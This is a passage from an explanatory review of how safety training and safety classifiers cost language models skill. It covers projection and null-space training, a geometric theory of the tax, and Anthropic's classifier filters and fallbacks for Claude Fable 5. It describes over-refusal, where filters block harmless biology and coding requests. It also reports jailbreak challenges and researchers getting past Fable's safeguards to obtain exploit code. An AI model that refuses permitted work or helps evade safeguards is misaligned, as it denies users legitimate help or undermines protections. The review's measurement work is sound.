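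After ordinary safety training in two stages, Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 51.9, but with projection it fell only to 64.0. Safety was about the same with both methods, slightly higher with projection on two tests and slightly lower on two. With projection, the model still lost 2.9 points on both MMLU and GPQA, and the MMLU loss was larger than with ordinary training. On Llama 3.1-8B, projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval, but the StrongREJECT score was 94 instead of nearly 100, and safety on a set of real user conversations fell from 59 to 46. Part of the gain on Llama may therefore have come from weaker safety. The choice of examples also matters, since protecting only helpfulness did little for the model's recall of facts.

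*Null-space constrained policy optimisation* (NSPO) protects what each layer does instead of a loss. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented the method at the ICLR conference in 2026. They feed 1,000 general examples through the model and collect the inputs K that reach each layer. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights W, so they allow only changes Δ for which

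ΔK = 0, and therefore (W + Δ)K = WK

The layer then gives the same output for those examples as before, however large the change. In practice, general inputs use nearly every direction at least a little. Niu and colleagues therefore permit changes along the directions that these inputs hardly use, which makes the protection approximate.

They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on safety data alone. Both models ended up less harmful than they had started on all seven safety tests. On HarmBench, for example, Qwen's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent. The largest losses over both models were small:

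- 0.70 points in mathematics, on olympiad problems (Llama, from 5.70 to 5.00)
- 0.02 points in coding (Qwen)
- 2.92 points in following instructions (Llama)

The loss in mathematics could be chance, given the variation between runs. Other scores rose, including Qwen's on the same olympiad problems.

Qwen was similarly safe when trained with NSPO or with a rival method, W-DOOR, which made it less harmful than NSPO did on two of the seven tests and more harmful on the other five. W-DOOR lowered Qwen's score on the MATH test from 74.8 to 37.2, while NSPO raised it slightly to 75.1. At least for that model and test, practically the whole loss was avoidable.

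When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept its skills better but became less safe. More examples use up more directions, which leaves fewer for safety training. This tradeoff may reflect a real limit, or the protected set may have included directions that the skills didn't need.

### Training only some attention heads

Attention heads are units inside a language model that determine which earlier words it uses at each point. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored every head for conflict between safety and general skills before safety training. A head scored high if training for safety and training for skills would push its weights in opposite directions, and if switching it off harmed general skills more than it affected refusals. The researchers then trained only the quarter of heads with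 the lowest scores.

The next table gives average scores on four tests of knowledge and mathematics and three tests of resistance to harmful prompts.

| Heads trained | Llama 3.1-8B, skills | Llama 3.1-8B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, skills | Qwen2.5-7B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
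| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 |

On Llama, training only the lowest-conflict quarter of the heads recovered 84 per cent of the lost skill and was slightly safer than training all of them. The biggest recovery was on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Training all the heads reduced that score from 87.4 to 20.8, while training the lowest-conflict quarter reduced it to 77.2, a loss of 10.2 points. But training a random quarter gave a score of 75.7 and was even safer, so most of the recovery came from training fewer heads. The choice of heads made a clearer difference on Qwen, where the lowest-conflict quarter beat the random one on both skills and safety. It was still 7 points less safe than training all the heads, so some of its advantage in skills may reflect weaker safety training. The same problem affects the results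 for Mistral-7B.

Even the "all heads" version in these experiments used low-rank updates, which is further evidence that low rank alone doesn't protect a skill. Part of the damage was that the model became less likely to write out its reasoning. When Cai and colleagues asked how many frogs live in two lakes, the model with all heads trained skipped the steps and gave a wrong total, while the model with selected heads trained went through them. A model that skips the steps may still be able to do the arithmetic if it is made to write them out.

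### Who pays more in other languages

Safety training could also make a model give vaguer answers to harmless questions about medicines or crime, even if its algebra score stays the same. Tests of mathematics and coding miss this because their questions rarely activate the safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss in six languages.

If a chatbot answers badly in Thai, the cause may be safety training or simply weak Thai. To separate the two, Yoon and colleagues compared each model with a copy of itself from which the refusals had been removed. Both versions answered 300 harmless prompts that look dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. The cost for a language L is

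Cost(L) = how often the judge prefers the copy without refusals

with ties counting as half. At 50 per cent the two versions are equally helpful. The table compares English with the average of the other five languages.

| Model | Cost in English | Cost in other languages | Difference | Difference for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
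| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces reasoning skill more in other languages than in English. Their figures support this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama-3.3, and Qwen3 loses more in English. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that fails to take effect outside English. That explanation is doubtful, because the safety-trained Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 6.7 per cent of dangerous prompts in English, 3.5 per cent in Chinese, and no more than 10.2 per cent in any of the languages.

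The costs for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 are below 50 per cent in every language, which means the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version. Removing the refusals may have damaged the copies, since they also did slightly worse on most ordinary tests. The absolute costs are therefore unreliable, but the gap between languages is more informative because the damage was similar across languages. On prompts that don't look dangerous, the gap shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of the extra cost comes from caution around sensitive subjects rather than a general loss of language skill. Much of this extra cost doesn't show up in refusal rates, because the safety-trained models answered but gave less usable information.

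Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One copy then got 20,000 more examples without safety content, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The loss was 57.9 per cent in English and 41.6 per cent in other languages, which matches the pattern for the larger Qwen3. This comparison avoids any damage from removing refusals, but it didn't cover Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, so the gap in those models remains unconfirmed. The two sets of extra examples also differed in language and source, so safety content may not explain the whole difference.

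Gemma-3 was about equally safe in all six languages, giving harmful answers to between 3.5 and 8.3 per cent of dangerous prompts. Its results in English suggest that the additional performance loss in the other languages is largely avoidable. Yoon and colleagues likewise blame training methods designed mainly around English.

### Is the loss inevitable?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes safety training as inevitably sacrificing performance. It covers work published up to June 2025, before any of the studies described above of low-rank updates, projection and selected attention heads. Huang and colleagues, who named the safety tax, wrote more cautiously that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts the tax as zero if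 a model reasons at least as well after safety training as before. By that standard, the tax was zero for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained.

One reason to expect only a small loss on unrelated skills is that the right answer to an algebra problem is the same for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A system could send harmful requests to a model that refuses and all others to the original model, and it would lose skill only when it misclassified a harmless request as harmful. This argument doesn't cover dual-use requests, where a safe answer may have to leave out something the user needs. It also doesn't account for the memory and computing a second model requires, and a single small model may not have the capacity for both safe behavior and all the original skills.

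The evidence for avoidable loss comes mostly from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and mostly from teaching them to refuse. Several experiments could show whether a remaining loss is interference during training or a real conflict:

- **Harmless training data.** Researchers could replace the safety examples with harmless ones of the same length and form. If reasoning suffers just as much, the safety content isn't to blame. Mou and colleagues did something similar on Llama 3.1-8B and found that low-rank training on finance or programming examples damaged general skills more than safety training did. The Safety Tax study had no such control.
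- **Training together.** They could train one model on reasoning and safety data in sequence and another on the same data mixed together, then compare their reasoning at equal rates of harmful answers. A smaller loss with mixed data would point to interference. DeepSeek's own safety stage for its R1 model aimed to refine reasoning at the same time, unlike the simplified version that Huang and colleagues tested.
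- **Brief retraining.** If a few hundred mathematics examples restored the lost skill and the model stayed equally safe, the two goals would be compatible in that model.
- **More room.** Niu and colleagues' experiment with more protected examples could be repeated on models of several sizes. If larger models kept both the skills and the safety, the conflict would come from limited capacity. A loss that persisted at every size and with every method would be better evidence of a real conflict, especially if it appeared only on requests where a helpful answer could also do harm.

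## A geometric account of which losses can be removed

The projection methods in the last section protect a skill by steering safety training away from the directions the skill uses. Young turns this idea into a theory of how much skill any training method must give up and how much of that loss would disappear in a larger model.

### Directions and a limit on movement

At each layer, a language model represents a text as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's *width*. The list marks a point in a space with d dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each skill to another. This assumption, called the *linear representation hypothesis*, has some experimental support. Young cites earlier work in which a model's refusals depended largely on a single direction.

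Training shifts the point by some amount δ. Let v be the safety direction and c the direction of a skill, both of length 1. The safety gain ΔS is how far the point moves along v, and the change in skill ΔC is how far it moves along c:

ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ

The shift may be no longer than a limit B, which stands for the penalty that usually keeps a chatbot close to the original model during RLHF. If α is the angle between v and c, the largest safety gain for a given change in skill is

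ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Two dimensions are enough to derive the formula, because movement perpendicular to both v and c uses up part of the limit without changing either score. With the skill on the horizontal axis, c = (1, 0) and v = (cos α, sin α). A shift δ = (x, y) changes the skill by x and safety by x cos α + y sin α. If x must equal ΔC, then y can be at most √(B² − ΔC²) by Pythagoras' theorem, and substituting these values into the change in safety gives the formula.

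With a limit of 1 and an angle of 120 degrees, the frontier includes these points:

| Change in skill | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −0.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| +0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.87 | 0 |

Using the whole limit for safety raises safety by 1 and lowers the skill by 0.5. Holding the skill fixed still raises safety by 0.87, so the entire loss of skill comes from pursuing the last 13 per cent of the safety gain. These changes are relative to the original model. A developer who used the whole limit for the skill would have raised it by 1, and even the model in the third row has less of the skill than that.

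With several skills, the amount of safety that training can gain without changing any of them depends on how much of v lies in the space that the skill directions span. Young calls the squared length of that part of v the *tax rate*, τ. Training can then gain B√(1 − τ) of safety. In the example, τ is cos² 120°, or 0.25, so the gain is about 0.87B.

### What a larger model would remove

Young divides the tax rate into two parts. The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from skills that overlap with safety in the training data. Persuasive writing is one of Young's examples, since persuading readers and manipulating them both require a writer to model what they believe and choose what will move them. The packing part arises because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular, so the safety direction ends up slightly aligned with unrelated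 skills.

If the directions of unrelated skills are random, the squared cosine of the angle between each of them and v averages 1/d. With m unrelated skills, the tax rate is therefore roughly

τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d

Suppose persuasion has a real overlap with safety of cos α = −0.3, so τ₀ = 0.09, and the model has 40 unrelated skills. The limit is again 1.

| Width | Packing part | Tax rate | Safety gain with every skill held fixed | Typical change in one unrelated skill if everything goes to safety |
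|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 16,000 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

If everything goes to safety, persuasion loses 0.3 at every width. The packing part shrinks only if the number of skills grows more slowly than the width. A model with a width of 16,000 and 640 unrelated skills would have the same packing part as the smallest model in the table.

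Based on this split, Young proposes plotting the loss on each task against model size. If the loss shrinks towards zero, it came from packing and scaling up will remove it. If it levels off, the overlap is real. Young expects the loss to vanish for arithmetic and translation and to level off for persuasive writing and chemistry. A small real overlap would be hard to detect, though. A skill with an overlap of 0.02 has an irreducible part of 0.0004, which is smaller than its packing part until the width passes 2,500, so in narrower models its tax rate would seem to be approaching zero.

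### Conflict or mutual benefit

The tax rate τ is a squared cosine, so it doesn't show whether safety and the skill conflict or benefit each other. For example, τ is 0.25 at both 120 and 60 degrees, but a change devoted entirely to safety lowers the skill by 0.5 at 120 degrees and raises it by 0.5 at 60 degrees. At zero degrees, the frontier formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and the skill rise together. At 180 degrees, it becomes ΔS = −ΔC, and they conflict directly.

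Both the first version of the paper and the 3 March 2026 revision nevertheless describe the trade-off at zero as "linear and unavoidable". The paper also calls angles near zero "the hard problem", although by its own formula they are the easiest case. Young derives a "negative tax" for skills that point partly the same way as safety, but one can't tell from the tax rate which skills those are.

The model-size test therefore has to track whether each skill improved or declined, and by how much, since a tax rate that levels off could reflect a lasting benefit. Random overlaps are positive as often as negative, so packing should improve about half of the unrelated skills and harm the other half. Packing alone can't explain a general decline like the one in the Safety Tax study, where all three reasoning scores fell.

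Young also predicts that the loss on each task will be proportional to τ, but in the formula the loss is proportional to cos α, which is the square root of τ for a single skill. Quadrupling the width should therefore halve the effect on an unrelated skill, rather than reduce it to a quarter as Young's prediction implies.

The square would make sense if the skill were already at its peak, but the frontier formula does not apply there. A small step in any direction from a peak lowers the skill by an amount that grows with the square of the step, so an angle of zero would be as harmful as one of 180 degrees. Young defines a skill's direction as the one in which the skill improves fastest, and at a peak no such direction exists.

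The limit B matters as much as the angle, and the developer partly chooses it. At 120 degrees, a model allowed to move 1.15 instead of 1 can gain the full 1 of safety without changing the skill. For the widest model in the second table, moving 5 per cent further would be enough. Within this theory, even the "irreducible" overlap causes an unavoidable loss only if the limit is fixed or if the safety direction lies entirely within the space of the skills. But a longer move could damage skills that nobody thought to protect, and the theory is reliable only for small moves.

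Young also concludes that holding a skill fixed can improve the trade-off between two other goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, if the skill helps one and hinders the other. The improvement is only relative, because Young states each gain as a share of the maximum possible with the skill fixed. The actual gains can't improve, since holding a skill fixed only rules out some of the possible shifts. Suppose the two goals have a cosine of −0.2 with each other, and the skill has a cosine of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. Fixing the skill raises the best equal gain from 63 to 73 per cent of the maximum but lowers the maximum from 1 to 0.87, so the actual gain stays at 0.63.

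### Bounds based on shared requests

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, reach a different kind of result by looking at the training data instead of directions. They start from a safe model and ask what happens when a developer trains it for a new task. One way to preserve safety is to mix in safety examples with a weight λ. The capability gap G, which is how much worse the model predicts the task's answers than the best possible model would, then satisfies

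G ≤ λ × the sum of p(x) D(x) over all requests x that occur in both data sets

Here p(x) is how often request x occurs in the safety data, and D(x) measures how much the two data sets' answers to it differ. For example, the gap is at most 0.03 if λ is 0.5, shared requests make up 2 per cent of the safety data, and D is 3 for each of them. If the data sets share no requests, the bound is zero.

This makes precise the earlier argument that safety constraints need not make a model worse at algebra. The conflict comes from dual-use requests, which get full answers in one data set and refusals in the other. However, Chen and colleagues assume that the model can learn any of the required combinations of answers, which rules out the shortage of room that causes the packing part in Young's theory.

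Despite the title, all the bounds are upper limits on the loss, so they can show that a loss is small but not that any loss is unavoidable. Young's frontier is exact if its assumptions hold.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a second method, which limits how far the weights may move from the safe model, much as B does in Young's theory. The loss of safety is then at most the permitted distance times a constant that describes how steeply safety can fall nearby. Their bound on capability doesn't depend on the permitted distance, so it would imply an improvement even at a distance of zero, where the model can't change. The bound can therefore hold only when the limit is loose enough.

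In experiments with Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the capability gap was smallest when the new task was programming, which shared few requests with the "safety" data. It was larger for general instructions, which resembled those data. These results support the idea that shared requests widen the gap. Restricting how far the weights could move limited capability more than mixing in examples did. But the "safety" data came from Orca, a general collection of instructions for tasks such as summarising and reasoning, so the experiments did not test refusals or harmful answers.

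### Do the assumptions hold?

Young reports no experiments. The theory treats one layer at a time and averages the shifts across inputs, so it may apply to average test scores but doesn't cover jailbreaks. Young doesn't count the success of null-space, low-rank and averaging methods as evidence for the theory, because that success would fit any theory that allows a range from full conflict to none.

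The 1/d rule for packing has some indirect support. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the vectors that four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, use to represent words and word fragments. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width. It is unknown whether the directions of safety and skills behave the same way.

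The assumption that safety has a distinct direction looks weaker. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights of five small models. They then trained the models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples and removed those directions from the resulting weight changes. This reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random directions did, and it hurt mathematics performance more. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping activity inside the models.

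In Young's terms, such an overlap could mean a high tax rate, which would make it hard to train a model for safety without reducing its skills. Yet Niu and colleagues made two models much safer with hardly any loss. The findings may be compatible, since Ponkshe and colleagues studied what happens when an already aligned model learns something new, not what safety training does to existing skills.

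*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) questions whether directions that start out perpendicular stay harmless. Further training on harmless tasks often damages safety, but it almost never would if it moved the model's n weights in a random direction. Only about k/n of the squared movement would then fall within k safety-sensitive directions. This reasoning resembles Young's packing argument.

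Their explanation is that training follows a curved path. Even if the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the gradient changes during training and can bend the path towards them. Under their assumptions, the movement into those directions grows at least with the square of training time early on, and the damage with the fourth power. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. Safety training might damage a skill in the same way, in which case an angle measured beforehand would understate the loss.

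Springer and colleagues tested part of this on two small models. When they trained all the weights, the overlap between the final weight changes and the sensitive directions separated most of the risky data sets from the benign ones. When they used low-rank updates, the overlap didn't clearly separate them. They did not measure the curvature itself because that would take too much computing.

### Early evidence on tasks and model size

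Yuan (2026) writes in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* that one result "may be read as an empirical instance" of Young's theory. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer certain answers about company filings, repeated the training eight times, and measured the average change on three tasks.

| Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extracting a company's ticker symbol, a section and a date | −0.55 points |
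| Writing a structured command for a software tool | −3.52 points |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | −30 points |

The losses clearly differ between tasks, as expected from the theory. But Yuan measured no angles, used only one model size and included no safety training. Most of the training examples rewarded long analytical answers, while the sorting task requires only a label. Much of the 30-point loss may therefore come from this difference in format, and a few sorting examples in the training data might remove it.

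Canale (2026) reviewed the studies on model size in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. The main evidence comes from two Anthropic projects described earlier. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones, whereas Askell and colleagues found a slight loss on Lambada that did not depend on size. These look like the two patterns in Young's test, but neither project compared the models at a fixed level of safety. The test requires measuring how much capability a model loses when it is trained to a fixed safety target, a quantity that Canale defines.

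Canale's own experiments, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measured the training effort needed to reach a target. The computing required to correct risky attitudes that the models expressed grew as the 0.48th power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much. The experiments did not measure the skill lost during this training, so a larger model could need more training and still lose less skill.

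A comparison across model sizes also has to keep the training recipe the same. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) put survey questions from the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models and measured how much more often each refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. Among the 17 safety-trained models of known size, this excess had almost no correlation with size (0.17, p = 0.52). But in one 32-billion-parameter model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9 to 36 per cent over three training stages, while the accuracy of its answers hardly changed between the last two. If the larger models in a comparison had gone through more of these stages, their results could level off or rise for reasons unrelated to any overlap between safety and skill.

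## Filters that block dangerous requests

A developer can avoid the damage that safety training does to unrelated skills by leaving the model's weights unchanged and adding a *safety classifier*. This is a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. If the classifier finds nothing wrong, the user gets the same answer as without it. The drawbacks are the computing power it uses and the harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic has published figures for both since early 2025.

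### The first filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. For example, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers used Claude to generate many sample requests and answers of both kinds, then translated and restyled them for variety. They trained one classifier on these examples to check requests and another to check answers, and included ordinary harmless requests in the training of both to reduce false alarms.

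Anthropic tested a prototype filter by offering up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used so much computing power that Anthropic thought it might be impractical.

An improved version had much smaller drawbacks. It used 23.7 per cent more computing than an unguarded model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations with ordinary users, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

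Anthropic judged from automated tests that the two versions were similarly robust. But when it opened the improved version to the public for a week, one participant found a universal jailbreak. The two trials used different questions and rules, so their results don't establish whether the improved version reduced refusals partly by being less safe.

### Checking the question and the answer together

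In January 2026 Anthropic presented a system that uses less computing power, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues developed in three steps (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). They first replaced the two separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks each part of the answer together with the question while Claude is still writing. The question usually shows whether an instruction to heat a mixture gently for an hour is part of a soup recipe or a method for making poison.

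In their tests, the exchange classifier refused about half as many requests as their version of the 2025 system, and attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often. But it needed 50 per cent more computing because a larger model now had to check every answer.

### Why two checks cost less than one

The second step was to put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share p of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost per exchange is

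c₁ + p c₂

In this system, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of exchanges. Taking the cost of the second check as 1, the average is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The two-stage arrangement uses 57 per cent less compute than running the second check on every exchange. The first check accounts for 77 per cent of the compute still used, because it runs on every exchange.

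The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. A newer and more efficient model for the second check accounts for a factor of 3. The two-stage arrangement accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 from this simple calculation.

Using two stages also keeps refusals down. A single classifier has to be accurate because everything it flags leads to a refusal. In a two-stage system, a false alarm at the first check only triggers the second, so the first can be simple, use little compute and flag many harmless requests.

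### Reusing the model's own signals

Since most of the remaining cost came from the first check, the third step was to replace it with a *linear probe*. While Claude writes, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers that it uses to choose the next word. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ contains the numbers from all the layers, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Claude calculates ψ anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per word fragment. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

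The probe sent 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second check. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the calculated average compute is 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. Measured compute also fell about eightfold.

The difficulty was training a probe that doesn't raise false alarms early in a conversation. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must estimate the probability of harm at every word. If two conversations begin with the same innocent chemistry question and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent probability of harm for the shared opening.

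Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position a weight proportional to exp(z), where z is the probe's score there before σ converts it to a probability. If the score is −2 in the opening and 3 in a later passage, the opening gets less than 1 per cent of the weight, so the probe can score it as harmless without being penalised in training. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens (word fragments) so that a single odd word could not block an answer.

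When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, the combination missed fewer harmful answers than either did alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

### What the 2026 version recovered

The table compares the stages, with computing measured relative to the researchers' version of the 2025 system. A strategy counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

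| System | Computing | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final system used 96.5 per cent less computing than the 2025 design. Anthropic's research summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the final system's extra computing at about 1 per cent of what the guarded model uses. If the final system is at least as safe as the 2025 design, nearly all of the earlier design's extra computing was avoidable.

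The evidence for that is good but not as strong as it looks in the last column. At the 2025 design's rate, attackers would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and about 12 per cent of the time they would have found one or none by luck. The three later systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts. That is less than half the earlier rate and harder to explain by chance. However, the systems guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the attackers' rewards between trials.

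Anthropic's summary also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 figure comes from the small 2025 sample, where the increase wasn't statistically significant. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which refusals fell by about a third. Refusals were even lower with the two-stage check, at 0.036 per cent. The last step may therefore have saved computing but caused a few more refusals. If so, a developer willing to spend more on computing could avoid some of the remaining refusals.

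Only one request in 2,000 is refused, but the refusals don't fall evenly on all users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If one request in a hundred concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on those, 5 per cent of chemistry and biology requests would be refused.

### Fable 5's wide safety margin

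The filters described so far covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Selected partners received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

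When a filter flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered it, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this a *fallback*. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions in early data. A fallback limits the ability of the model that writes the answer, unlike OpenAI's safe-completions, which limit the answer's content.

Anthropic deliberately set a wide safety margin and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. It no longer trusted a narrow filter, partly because the new model could do real scientific work. For example, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

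Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, comparing them shows how much the filters reduce performance. Anthropic found that Fable's test scores were close to those of Mythos where the filters did not trigger, and close to those of Opus 4.8 where they did. The overall loss is therefore the share of requests that fall back to Opus 4.8 multiplied by the average difference in performance between Mythos and Opus 4.8 on those requests.

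Both numbers were high for research biologists. In a blind comparison, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 per cent of the time. A fallback to Opus 4.8 might also end in a refusal if that model was as strict about harmless protein-design requests as Opus 4.7 was in *RefusalBench*.

Complaints came quickly. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) appeared the day after the release, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. Interconnects' newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but said they were consistent with Anthropic's stated principles. It more strongly criticized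 separate safeguards on the development of advanced language models, which Anthropic had described in the system card, a long technical report.

Anthropic agreed that the filters were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users, but said that a reply from Opus is far better than a refusal and that more than 95 per cent of sessions had no fallback. Both points are reasonable for the average user, but they are little help to a biologist, who might have a fallback in nearly every session.

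### Blocking one more behaviour

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

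The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic's tests suggest that this extra blocking prevented little harm. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. An attacker whose request Fable blocked could have used one of those models instead.

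Anthropic argues for blocking a wide margin of harmless requests around the dangerous ones because many jailbreaks get only slightly past a filter's boundary. With a wide margin, these jailbreaks probably reach only harmless requests, but with a narrow one they could reach dangerous ones. The margin is like the allowance for sensor error around a robot arm, which also reduces performance when nothing goes wrong. But the arm's allowance is based on measured errors, while Anthropic has to guess how far an unknown jailbreak might reach.

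The alternative in June was to offer no access at all, which left every user without the model for nearly three weeks. The extra false alarms were a small loss by comparison, but much of that loss looks avoidable when measured against a filter that blocked only requests that other models couldn't already fulfill.

Anthropic's later decisions support this view. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users could now use the new model to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop ways to exploit them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect the cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60 per cent less often. This reduction reflects both a narrower rule and a more accurate classifier, and Anthropic did not report how much each contributed.

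The same announcement reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. The models are identical apart from their safeguards, so the remaining loss from the filters is probably about 5 points, or 8 per cent of Mythos 5.1's score. Opus 4.8 completed the flagged security tasks, and the loss would presumably have been larger if Fable had simply refused them.

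### The August cut in biology fallbacks

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a rewritten classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give doctors more support. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to a weaker model, by then the newer Opus 5.

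The developers rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. They therefore changed both the rule and the method of enforcing it.

An 85 per cent drop doesn't by itself show that 85 per cent of the loss was avoidable. Such a drop can arise in two ways, as these invented figures illustrate.

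| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked, of 10,000 | Dangerous requests missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 1 |
| Retrained to tell requests apart better | 300 | 1 |
| Original, with a less sensitive setting | 300 | 6 |

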